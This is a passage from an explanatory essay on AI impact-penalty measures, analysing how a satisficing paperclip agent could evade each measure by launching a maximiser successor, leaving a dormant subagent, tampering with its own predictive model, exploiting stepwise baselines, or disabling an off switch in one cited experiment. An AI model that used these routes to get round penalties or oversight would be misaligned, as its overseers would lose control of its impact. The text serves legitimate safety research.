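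Vamplew and colleagues also found that these rules interact badly with errors in the agent's estimates. A small error has little effect on an agent that adds its scores together. With a threshold, the same error can move an action across the threshold and change which goal decides. If the paperclip agent estimates plan A's chance of success at 0.949 instead of 0.97, it rejects plan A without using the second goal to compare it with C. *gTLO* describes another source of error. The original method learned values that it had already cut off at the threshold, which could bias them badly. In effect, this caps each outcome before averaging instead of capping the average, so an action that averages 10 clips can fail a threshold of 9. Later versions learn the full values and apply the threshold only when choosing an action. Researchers were still studying problems with estimates in 2024, when *Issues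 with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* addressed interference between values and sensitivity to overestimates.

Applying the rule step by step causes a more basic problem. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that thresholded Q-learning, the usual method, lacks the theoretical guarantees of ordinary Q-learning and fails on a class of problems in which the first goal is to reach a certain state and the later goals concern how the agent gets there. The satisfied paperclip agent faces this kind of problem, since it must reach a state with ten clips while having little impact.

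Suppose that at each step the agent considers only actions after which it could still succeed with probability 0.95, and takes the one with the least immediate impact. In the morning, and again an hour later, waiting passes this test and changes nothing, so the agent waits. Eventually it is too late to bend the clips by hand, but waiting still passes as long as plan C could meet the deadline. When the agent finally has to act, C may be the only plan left, even though the agent followed the rule at every step and would have ranked C last if it had compared whole plans in the morning. It could avoid this by judging each action by the total impact of everything that would follow, including its own later choices, but that requires an accurate forecast of those choices and an impact measure that counts what a successor does.

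### Freedom within a target

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators work on aspiration-based agents, whose goals are targets to hit instead of quantities to maximise. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page lists their posts from October 2023 to April 2024. The design by Dima and colleagues that keeps an expected total within a given set comes from the same project. The set can also consist of probabilities. For example, a designer could require the probability of ten clips to be at least 0.95 and the probability of some unwanted event to be at most 0.01. The second requirement is then part of the primary goal instead of a secondary goal used only to break ties.

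The algorithm avoids some of the trouble with step-by-step choice by passing a target from each state to the next. Before it acts, the agent works out which expected totals it could still achieve after each action. It then gives each possible next state a target, chosen so that the targets average to the original one. The agent is guaranteed to meet the original target if its model of the world is correct and the target is achievable. Targets can narrow along the way, so an agent that starts with "at least this much" can later have a target whose upper end is below the most it could achieve. This gives it a reason not to maximise, which a plain satisficer lacks.

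The designer can apply safety criteria to the actions that keep the target within reach. One criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar work. In the single-target case, the first term for an action is log(p̂/π⁰), where p̂ is a provisional estimate of 1/3 and π⁰ is the probability that the default policy takes that action. If people launch a paperclip maximiser one time in a million, the term is about 12.7. If they bend the wire by hand nine times in ten, it is about −1. This counts against plan C without requiring a forecast of what the maximiser would do. However, it depends on recognising the launch as something people hardly ever do, rather than as switching on a machine, which they do all the time.

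Another criterion, the disordering potential, is the entropy, or average unpredictability, of the future if the agent followed the most disordering policy available to it, whether deliberately or through a malfunction. Minimising it should discourage the agent from gathering powers it could misuse. It may not discourage the agent from building a successor, because an unstoppable machine that reliably turns everything into paperclips makes the future more predictable.

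Dima and colleagues advise against choosing the action that scores best on such criteria, because optimising a safety criterion can also have unintended consequences. They suggest choosing at random, with each action's probability proportional to exp(−βg), where g is its combined score on the criteria and β sets how strongly the choice favours low scores. The table shows the effect for three possible scores of plan C when β is 1, A scores 1 and B scores 3.

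| Score of plan C | Choice of a strict minimiser | Chance that the random rule picks C |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | A | effectively 0 |
| 2 | A | 24% |
| 0.5 | C | 59% |

The random rule makes a badly mistaken impact score less dangerous. When the measure ranks C as the mildest plan, the strict minimiser always builds the maximiser, while the random one does so a little over half the time. But if the measure underestimates C and still scores it as higher-impact than A, the strict minimiser avoids C and the random one may still choose it. The risk also accumulates, because the random agent draws again at every step and needs to pick the launch only once. Randomising is a sensible precaution against small side effects, but a poor substitute for a measure that counts the successor's output.

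The paper discusses these criteria but does not test them on tasks with side effects. Its numerical experiments measure how much computing the method needs, using randomly generated decision trees with two actions and two possible next states at each step. The actions in these trees do not stand for anything, so none of them represents building another agent.

### The nearest thing to a successor

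Of these experiments, those in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) come closest to delegation. They test a penalty on changes in what the agent could achieve. The test world, SafeLife, is a grid of cells that live, die and spread by fixed rules. At each step the agent can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a living cell next to it. A cell it creates can set off changes that continue after the agent has moved away.

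The researchers score side effects by measuring the distance between the arrangement of green cells at the end of the episode and the arrangement that would have developed without the agent's interference. Disturbing one green pattern adds roughly 4 to the score. The score includes whatever the agent's cells have done to the green patterns by the end, however long ago the agent created them. But the researchers use this score to evaluate the agent afterwards, and the agent learns from a different penalty. The cells are also unlike a maximising successor, because they have no goal, do not look for resources or work around obstacles, and cannot act on the agent's behalf.

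The experiments described here, from 2020 to 2024, show that an agent can put a task first and still avoid dirtying a rug or dropping a bottle. This is some evidence that the ordering works when the agent does everything itself. It is hardly any evidence about plan C, because none of the experiments gives the agent an action that creates another decision-maker. Naiff and Goel understand why researchers are tempted to study simplified settings, since even defining low impact is hard, but they warn against oversimplifying because the aim is an agent that acts in the real world.

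A small extension of the box-pushing grid would test delegation directly. The agent could push the box itself, switch on a robot that delivers one box and stops, or switch on a robot that keeps delivering boxes across every rug in the building. Researchers would have to run the episode long after the first delivery and compare the damage counted in the agent's penalty with the actual damage.

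## Penalising changes to a list of facts about the world

Armstrong first proposed penalising changes to a list of facts for an agent that could only build a successor. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a "master" AI gets a single action, writing the source code of a "disciple" that then goes to work in an open factory. The utility from the master's main goal rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. Like the start signal described earlier, the code might be lost as it travels along a wire, and the penalty is the difference between the futures with and without its arrival. Armstrong hoped the master would choose a disciple that makes a few thousand clips and stops. The master cannot escape the penalty by delegating, because the penalty covers only what the disciple does.

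### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein developed this into a measure they call "twenty billion questions". The designers choose millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that an agent could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The agent forecasts these facts twice, once assuming it was switched on and once assuming it was not.

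Comparing complete descriptions of the world would not work. Each one either contains the running AI or does not, so one of its two probabilities is always zero. The list avoids this by grouping worlds into cells. If V_w is the set of values that the facts take in world w, then all worlds with the same values belong to the same cell. X is the event that the start signal reaches the AI, and ¬X the event that it does not. The penalty is:

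R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

The agent calculates the probability of each combination of values with the AI on and with the AI off. R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination.

Nobody has to measure the facts, because the agent only forecasts them. The definitions can be rough. The stock exchange's closing numbers could be defined as whatever signal comes out of a certain wire, and if the exchange disappeared, the change in that signal would count. But some facts have to stay off the list because the agent changes them just by running, such as its own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the agent's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

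The next table applies the formula to the three paperclip plans. It uses invented probabilities and only two facts, the price of wire and the brightness of the county at night.

| Values of the two facts | AI off | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.9000 | 0.8999 | 0.8990 | 0.0100 |
| Only the wire price unusual | 0.0500 | 0.0501 | 0.0510 | 0.0100 |
| Only the brightness unusual | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 |
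| Both unusual | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.9700 |
| Largest gap from "AI off" (R) | | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.9600 |

All three plans clear the 0.95 threshold, so the satisfied agent takes the one with the lowest R and bends the wire by hand.

Under the weighted sum u − μR, if success is worth 0.95, the agent prefers doing nothing to C once μ is above about 0.99. It still prefers A to doing nothing until μ reaches 9,500. Armstrong and Levinstein want R to have no upper bound, but this version cannot exceed 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities. So if μ is below 0.95, no disaster is large enough to make the agent prefer doing nothing.

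### Why delegation brings no discount

The table does not record who bought the wire or switched on the lights. R is 0.96 whether the agent runs the mines and factories itself or builds a maximiser to run them and then switches itself off. Naiff and Goel conclude that creating a subagent is irrelevant to measures of this kind, because only the state of the world matters. This is not true of indexical measures.

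In 2020 Armstrong asked whether, under several impact measures, an agent could build a subagent without triggering the penalty, and whether having one would help it evade the penalty. For the twenty billion questions measure, he answered yes to the first question and generally no to the second. The agent can build the subagent because the measure penalises changes to the world rather than increases in power, so an idle subagent adds no penalty. But the agent has no incentive to build one, because the measure penalises the subagent's changes as much as the agent's own.

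This matches his earlier view in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that most reduced-impact methods keep subagents from having much influence, but don't prevent their creation or require their destruction. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he claimed that such methods can prevent the creation of subagents by requiring the AI's interventions to be non-disruptive or undetectable. For a list of facts, the weaker 2015 claim seems right, because building a successor incurs a penalty only if it changes a fact on the list.

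A plain satisficer has no incentive to build a maximiser but may still build one, so the absence of an incentive would not be much comfort by itself. The list gives the satisfied agent a reason not to build one. The agent prefers A to any successor that would disturb the listed facts more than A does, and is indifferent only when the two have exactly the same R.

All of this depends on what the world would be like without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal failed, people would probably try again with a second AI. If the agent expects that second AI to launch a paperclip maximiser, then the world without the first AI is also full of paperclips. Plan C is then the least disturbing option, and the satisfied agent has a positive reason to choose it. If the agent expects the second AI to bend ten clips by hand, it will bend ten clips by hand too. Armstrong and Levinstein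 suggest that designers could prevent the agent from taking such later attempts into account, but leave the details to other work.

### Facts that are not on the list

Armstrong conceded in 2012 that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing any country's GDP. More plausibly, it could interfere with the instruments that report GDP. He proposed adding more facts and more ways of estimating them. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this should quickly make the measure harder to get around, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of facts and the agent has to satisfy every constraint at once. They accept that an AI already in control of the world could set the facts to any values it liked, so the list has to prevent it from gaining that control.

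An agent that wants as many clips as possible has a strong motive to look for facts missing from the list, since a maximiser that disturbed only those facts would give it more clips without any penalty. The satisfied agent gains nothing from the extra clips, so it would choose such a maximiser over bending wire only if their penalties were tied or the maximiser somehow disturbed the listed facts less.

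Choosing the list is hard without deciding what matters to people. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which over a billion years will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass. Krakovna said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of human values. However, the list does not have to consist of things people value. Naiff and Goel point out that the disappearance of the Moon would be a good sign of high impact even if nobody cared about the Moon itself, because it would affect so much else. A change in Io's rotation could be a similar sign.

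Adding facts to the list can shrink the penalty. Suppose the designers add thirty yes-or-no facts that are as unpredictable as coin tosses whatever the agent does. Each row of the table then splits into about a billion equally likely cells, and every gap shrinks by the same factor, so C's penalty falls from 0.96 to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The satisfied agent still ranks the plans in the same order, but an agent that uses a weighted sum needs a μ about a billion times larger to get the same protection. The 2012 version added up the gaps over all the cells instead of taking the largest, so C scores 1.92 with or without the coin tosses.

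Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a measure of how much the AI's existence changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set, chosen to represent everything people might care about. This reduces the risk of leaving out an important fact, but somebody still has to choose the set. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, could choose it.

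### Beyond the border or the deadline

The list can also be limited to a certain region or period. One commenter under the 2012 post proposed a narrow version, in which the AI works in a sealed box and is penalised only for changes to the outside world over the next hour. After half an hour, its operators destroy everything in the box except a stored answer, which they read once the hour is over. The commenter admitted that the AI could send out minions that wait an hour before taking over the world, but thought it would be hard to get them out of the box without a predictable effect outside it.

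A successor could also operate in a place that the listed facts do not cover. Armstrong noted in 2020 that an agent might want to build one there, but only because it might want to go there itself. In this case, building a successor is just an indirect way of using a gap already in the list.

If the satisfied agent needs ten clips on the table by evening, it gains nothing from a machine that starts work next year or on a distant planet. It is indifferent to building one, or prefers not to if the construction would disturb the listed facts. But if the ten clips could be anywhere, making them beyond the border might have a lower R than making them on the bench, and the agent would then have a reason to send a successor. That successor would need to make only ten clips, but neither of the agent's goals would penalise building one that never stopped.

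### A successor that has not woken up

An agent that measured its impact only by the present state of the world could build a maximiser and leave it dormant without penalty, because the machine would not yet have changed anything. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is based on predictions, so it can include what the machine will do later.

Suppose the agent bends the clips by hand and also builds a maximiser that has a probability q of ever waking up. The forecast is then a mixture of the columns for A and C. When q is one in a thousand, R is about 0.00099, roughly ten times the score for A alone. When q is one in a million, R is 0.0001009, still slightly higher than the score for A. The satisfied agent therefore has a reason not to build the maximiser, although a very weak one. If the agent is certain that the maximiser will never wake, and building it disturbs no listed facts, the agent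 is indifferent to building it.

This changes if bending the wire by hand has only a 0.94 chance of success. Building C outright would meet the threshold, but so would building a dormant maximiser that switches on only if the agent fails. The agent needs one more percentage point, so it can set the maximiser to switch on after about one failure in six. This raises the chance of success to 0.95 and gives an R of about 0.0096, a hundredth of the score for C. If the agent has no safer backup, it has a positive reason to build this machine, and there is then about a 1% chance that the maximiser will switch on.

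A machine that the agent expects to stay dormant could still be dangerous if the agent is wrong. Armstrong worried about this in 2015, writing that it would be "less than ideal" to have subagents still around if the definition of influence turned out to have holes.

### Butterfly effects

Every action moves some air, and weather is chaotic, so even a small movement eventually changes which storms occur. Arbital warns that this could give every action the same maximum penalty, which would leave the satisfied agent indifferent between A and C, as gravity did with Yudkowsky's count of disturbed things. An agent that would benefit from a hurricane could also cause one deliberately at no extra penalty, since its actions would change the weather anyway.

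Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing forecasts instead of outcomes. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob, partly because there are apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but the AI could not have predicted it, so it would have given Alice the same chance of winning whichever breakfast it made.

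According to the 2012 post, the agent should estimate the two probabilities separately before subtracting one from the other. If it thinks a hurricane has a 2% chance with the AI on and a 2% chance with it off, the gap is zero, even if it is sure that the hurricanes in the two worlds would be different. If it estimated the gap directly, it would judge the gap to be large because it knows the hurricanes would differ.

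Commenters disagreed about whether this was enough. One imagined a hurricane that occurs exactly when an odd number of a million events happen. Changing any one event changes the outcome, but if at least one of the others is as random as a coin toss, the probability of a hurricane stays at 50%. Another commenter replied with an example in which an AI is asked whether a certain computer program ever halts, and knows that its answer will prove a theorem, which will lead to new physics and then to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer would also have consequences. Comparing forecasts does not help here, because the AI can predict the large effects. This matters less for paperclips, because plan A starts no such chain of effects.

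Another worry on Arbital is that an agent penalised only for foreseeable effects might feel free to release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. A list that includes totals would prevent this, since the agent could still predict a rise in the number of deaths. The same applies to plan C, where the agent may not know which mine the maximiser will open first but can predict that most of the world's steel will become paperclips.

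### Relying on the agent's own predictions

A commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested starting with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells like the one in SafeLife. There, the master could simulate the grid with and without the disciple and compare the results directly. In the real world, the agent has to rely on an imperfect model.

Even accidental errors in predicting R are dangerous, because the satisfied agent looks for the plan with the lowest predicted R. If it considers ten thousand versions of plan C and mistakenly scores one below 0.0001, its low-impact goal will lead it to choose that version and build a maximiser instead of bending the wire by hand.

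The agent might also change the part of itself that makes the predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were at least as committed, but they do not find this fully reassuring. They warn against defining the predictions as something like the output of a particular box, since the AI could alter the box. Naiff and Goel compare this to an agent tampering with its own reward. They think the incentive to tamper is even greater here, because changing the model that computes the penalty can also help the agent achieve its goals in the real world.

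Whether the satisfied agent has this incentive depends on how its designers define R. If R is what the agent's present model predicts, tampering with the model does not help, because the present model can predict what the altered agent would do. If R is whatever number the model outputs later, altering the model may be the best way to reduce R, and once the agent has done so, the penalty no longer restrains it from building a maximiser.

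### Leaving no trace

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose that the AI's existence should be undetectable later. They compare the AI to someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If nobody today could work out whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact.

The paper makes this precise with a hypothetical ideal reasoner that has unlimited computing power and examines the world at a later date, perhaps fifty years on. The reasoner can look anywhere the AI's influence could have reached by then. Ideally, the evidence would be equally likely whether or not the AI had been switched on. Since such a reasoner might always find some trace, the paper also measures how hard the AI is to detect. The reasoner receives a random share ρ of all the evidence, and the measure is the smallest ρ at which one hypothesis (that the AI was switched on, or that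 it wasn't) is expected to make that evidence more than ten times as likely as the other does. A larger ρ means a less detectable AI, so designers would have to penalise a quantity that falls as ρ rises, such as 1 − ρ.

A simplified calculation shows why a surviving successor would incur a large penalty. If any single trace is enough to reveal the AI, and the evidence contains only one, the reasoner needs half of the evidence for an even chance of finding it. With a thousand traces, the reasoner needs only about 0.07% of the evidence for the same chance of finding at least one. A paperclip maximiser would leave far more than a thousand traces, so the reasoner would need even less.

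In 2015 Armstrong called this approach probably the most promising for controlling subagents, because an AI that wants to erase all traces of its existence would presumably count its subagents among them. The dormant machine in the cupboard is such a trace even if it is never switched on, so the satisfied agent has a reason not to build it, or to dismantle it before the inspection. The agent may not care about a successor that starts work after the inspection, but that successor would have to exist in some undetectable form until then.

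The agent still has to estimate what the ideal reasoner would find, so it could make the same kinds of mistakes as before. The ten paperclips are also a trace, which gives the agent a reason to get rid of them unless the designers make an exception.

### Exceptions that make the agent useful

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the AI's output out of the penalty. If the AI sends a message O, the formula becomes:

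R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

This measure compares two worlds with the same message, one where the AI wrote it and one where a random process produced it by chance. Anything people do because of the message happens in both worlds, so the AI is not penalised for it. If the message O is a blueprint for a paperclip maximiser and somebody builds it, the maximiser has no measured impact. The paper acknowledges that the message itself can still be very dangerous. The satisfied agent has a reason to get its clips by sending messages, because their effects are not penalised, but it is indifferent between sending the blueprint and asking someone to bend ten clips.

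Another of the paper's exceptions covers two AIs, Alice and Bob, which have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice provides one coordinate and Bob the other. Each calculates its impact as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and the AI's own coordinate would make no difference. Both therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

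In *High impact from low impact* (2015), Armstrong pointed out that this brings back the subagent problem. Alice could build an agent that behaves well if Bob is off and wildly if he is on. Her penalty covers only the case where Bob is off, but in reality he is on. In their 2017 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein consider having each AI write a subagent that carries a general idea of low impact into the real situation, but this runs into a similar difficulty. A rule such as "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if he is on" also counts as low impact when Bob is off, and they know of no easy way to exclude such artificial rules. A satisfied agent in Alice's position would gain nothing from the war, but it would have no reason to prefer a subagent that avoided it.

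## Penalising lost options: relative reachability

Armstrong and Levinstein's method requires someone to choose a good list of facts. Krakovna and colleagues avoid that choice by asking which states of the world the agent could still bring about. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole, so it has lost options. A paperclip maximiser that melts down a city loses far more options.

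The measure starts from reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here π is a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each state. N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under that policy, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, speed does not matter, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

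One possible penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ the baseline state. It measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But any irreversible action makes this impossible and incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where the box can still be moved. After either push, the agent can't return to the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore incur a penalty of 1, and with every baseline the agent took the shorter path and left the box in the corner.

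Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the agent calculates how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, counting zero if it is no harder, then averages the results. With this penalty, the agent in the grid took the longer path. Because the formula counts only losses, gaining access to a thousand new states adds no penalty and doesn't offset any loss.

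### Two vases

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases. The agent can break either vase, so the room has four states. With γ equal to 1, the table has a 1 wherever the agent can get from the state on the left to the state at the top.

| From | Both intact | Only vase 1 broken | Only vase 2 broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
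| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both vases are intact in the baseline and the agent has broken vase 1. It can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it loses access to three states and the penalty is 3/4. If vase 2 is broken in the baseline and the agent has ended up with vase 1 broken instead, it has lost access to one state and gained access to another. Only the loss counts, so the penalty is 1/4.

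The same calculation for a larger number of vases gives a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ for breaking k of them. The first broken vase adds 1/2 to the penalty, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The satisfied agent needs the penalty only to rank outcomes, and breaking more vases still ranks as worse. But an agent that weighs the penalty against its task has little reason to spare the tenth vase once it has broken nine. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback, which could make the later vases count for more.

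### A machine that breaks the vases

Now suppose the agent can switch on a machine. The machine breaks one vase at every step in which the agent does nothing, and stands still whenever the agent moves. This follows a pattern from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, in which the successor leaves the agent's abilities alone while the agent is using them. Suppose also that the state descriptions include only the vases. The table gives the penalty at each step, with a rollout discount factor of 0.99.

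| Step | What the agent does | Vases afterwards | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switches on the machine | Both intact | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Nothing | One broken | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Nothing | Both broken | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Each later step | Nothing | Both broken | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The agent loses no options when it switches on the machine, because it could still step in and bring about any of the four states. It starts losing options at step 2, and the inaction baseline penalises it for those losses, since both vases would be whole if it had never acted.

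At step 2 the agent does nothing, which is also the action used in the stepwise baseline, so without rollouts the penalty compares two identical states of the room. R(s′; x) − R(s; x) is then zero for every x, and the penalty stays at zero however much the machine destroys.

Armstrong first compared impact measures in February 2020 and concluded that how much a successor helps an agent evade relative reachability depends on the baseline. Krakovna asked in a comment whether the stepwise baseline was the only cause of the problem, or whether measures based on options also contributed. She suspected that the twenty billion questions measure would have the same problem with a stepwise baseline. In the meantime, she added the problem to her list of that baseline's faults, alongside the car on a winding road. Armstrong confirmed her suspicion in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*.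 Under the stepwise baseline, if the agent does nothing, the actual and baseline states are identical, so any measure of the distance between them is zero, at least in a world without chance events. The stepwise baseline alone is therefore enough to cause the failure. The choice of deviation measure matters once the designers have switched to the inaction baseline.

### The bill at the moment of launch

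With rollouts, the agent's penalty at step 1 reflects what the machine will do later. Krakovna and colleagues average the reachability of each state along the simulated future, giving the situation k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. In the vase room, the agent can still reach every state at first, but it has lost access to half of them one step later and three quarters from then on, so the weighted average loss is 0.74.

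A commenter under Armstrong's post argued that only the version with rollouts was worth discussing, because the other version fails even without a successor. Armstrong replied that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the successor. His illustrated post explains that the successor cannot behave well only in the simulation, because the agent does nothing both there and in reality, so the successor cannot tell the two apart.

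However, the weights are larger for the near future. If the machine stands idle for 500 steps before it breaks the first vase, the penalty for switching it on falls from 0.74 to about 0.005. Krakovna and colleagues criticise an earlier kind of rollout for comparing the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Their own version covers the whole future, but the penalty is still much smaller if the successor waits before acting. Designers could weaken this effect by setting γ closer to 1.

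Armstrong also pointed out that penalising the agent for building the successor is not enough, because the penalty has to be larger than the penalty for the agent's other ways of doing its job. The agent is penalised once for building the successor, then not at all while it stays idle. That single penalty is at most 1, because it is an average of losses that are each at most 1. The total penalty for driving the car along the winding road has no such limit, because every bend adds to it. If each of a hundred bends adds 0.02, the penalty for careful driving is 2, which is more than the penalty for launching a machine that does the driving and then wrecks the world. The commenter accepted that this was a general fault of rollouts. It matters less for a short job such as bending ten clips.

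All this depends on the agent foreseeing what its successor will do. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, a perfect simulator supplied the results of doing nothing, while the agents learned reachability from their own moves, assuming that no state led to any other until they had seen it happen. Such an agent would treat an unfamiliar world full of paperclips as a dead end and penalise it heavily, which errs on the side of safety. But the simulator would first have to predict that world. The exact measure also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

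By 2021 Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline, for a reason unrelated to successors. In her interview with AXRP, she described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The open door then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for closing it. She leaned towards an inaction baseline but was not satisfied with that either, because an agent that runs for years compares the world with an increasingly remote one in which it never acted. She regarded the choice of baseline as an open question.

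### Why a helper cannot weaken a penalty on losses

Even with an inaction baseline, relative reachability is an indexical measure, so its formula leaves out the successor's own abilities. Armstrong gave a short mathematical argument that this omission does not leave a gap in this measure.

Take any state x, and let b be its reachability in the baseline. Let a be its reachability for the agent after it has built the successor, with the successor following its program. Let p be its reachability if the agent and the successor both did everything they could to get to x. Then p is at least as large as a, because the pair could always choose to do what the agent and the programmed successor would have done anyway. The penalty for x shrinks, or stays the same, as reachability rises. So

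max(b − p, 0) ≤ max(b − a, 0)

The left side is the penalty the designers would want for the agent and successor together, and the right side is the penalty the agent incurs. If b is 1, a is 0.6 and p is 0.9, the intended penalty is 0.1 and the agent incurs 0.4. Adding a successor can therefore make the rule stricter than intended, but never more lenient. A robot in Armstrong's gridworld that gives its legs to a helper is penalised for the places it can no longer reach, even if the helper can walk there.

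The argument relies on the formula counting only losses. With a penalty on gains, max(p − b, 0) is at least as large as max(a − b, 0), so the penalty may be too small for what the agent and its successor can do together. This is why Armstrong concluded in *Subagents and impact measures*, his summary of the February 2020 posts, that successors let an agent become stronger than an indexical penalty would allow, but not weaker. Relative reachability is meant to keep the agent able to reach many states, and a successor does not undermine that.

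### Enough power to keep every option open

According to a comment under the same summary, attainable utility and relative reachability have the same formal problem with successors, but differ in practice because attainable utility calls for low power and relative reachability for high power. Naiff and Goel object to relative reachability for that reason. They accept that successors do not break the measure directly, but argue that a successor lets the agent gain power, and that a powerful enough agent has so many ways of acting that it can take drastic actions and still keep all its options.

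When reachability is discounted, a more powerful agent incurs a smaller penalty for the same damage. If an agent needs 100 steps to repair a broken vase and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the reachability of the repaired state is 0.37, a loss of 0.63. An agent that can repair the vase in two steps loses only 0.02. With γ equal to 1, neither agent loses any reachability.

Krakovna and colleagues found something similar in an experiment where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With an inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only, the agent disabled the switch. When the penalty also covered gains, the agent left it alone. They report that this did not hold in another test world, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making changes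 that people want.

Attainable utility preservation measures the agent's ability to earn a range of rewards, and can penalise both gains and losses in that ability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats it as a generalisation of relative reachability and builds on it rather than on relative reachability. For the satisfied agent, though, switching to a penalty on gains gives up the protection the inequality provides.

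How much harm the agent could do while keeping its options depends on how the designers describe states. If a description identifies individual people, rebuilding cannot restore a state in which a dead person is alive. A coarser description might treat a replacement as equivalent. For large worlds, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving credit for reaching a state similar to the target, with more credit the closer the two are. A good enough replica of a melted-down city could then earn nearly full credit.

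The formula also counts only the agent's options, not those of the people around it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that a state can remain reachable entirely because of what other agents can do. An assistant could steadily reduce a bystander's influence without making any state unreachable, so reachability measures would not change. Likewise, a maximiser could imprison everyone without reducing measured reachability, as long as it could still release them.

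### Bending wire or building the maximiser

For the three paperclip plans, suppose that cutting enough wire for ten clips puts one state in a thousand out of reach. Plan B's machine wastes some wire and puts two in a thousand out of reach, while plan C's maximiser eventually does the same to nine tenths of all states. The agent can take either machine apart before switching it on, so assembly adds no penalty, and both machines stand still whenever the agent moves. The figures are total penalties with undiscounted reachability. For the inaction baseline, they compare the worlds after each plan has finished.

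| Plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Stepwise baseline with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bend the clips by hand | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B: build a machine that stops at ten | 0.002 | 0 | just under 0.002 |
| C: build a maximiser | 0.9 | 0 | about 0.8 |
| The satisfied agent's choice | A | B or C | A |

With the inaction baseline, the second goal works as its designers hoped and Plan A ranks first. With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the second goal does harm, because the penalty covers wire the agent cuts itself but not what a machine does. Plan A then ranks last, and B and C tie on both goals. Adding rollouts puts A first again, provided that the maximiser starts work soon. The figure of 0.8 is for a maximiser that starts destroying things after about ten steps. If it made the ten clips and then waited a thousand steps, all its later destruction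 would add only about 0.00004 to the penalty, and a small saving in wire could outweigh that.

Naiff and Goel's objection applies even with the inaction baseline. Suppose the maximiser would restore anything it had destroyed if the agent ordered it to. States the agent can bring about by giving orders count as reachable, so plan C now loses no options and scores 0, while bending the wire by hand still scores 0.001. So the agent builds the maximiser and never has to give the order. To beat plan A, the maximiser must be able to restore all but one in a thousand of the states the agent could otherwise have reached. If the states distinguish individual people, a maximiser that kills even one person would probably fail this test, but one that imprisons everybody could pass.

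## Penalising changes in the agent's own power: attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability lets an agent become as powerful as it likes, provided it keeps its options open. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give an agent its main reward and a set of auxiliary rewards, which are other goals that it never has to pursue. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could pursue each auxiliary reward after taking that action, and how well after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

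Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

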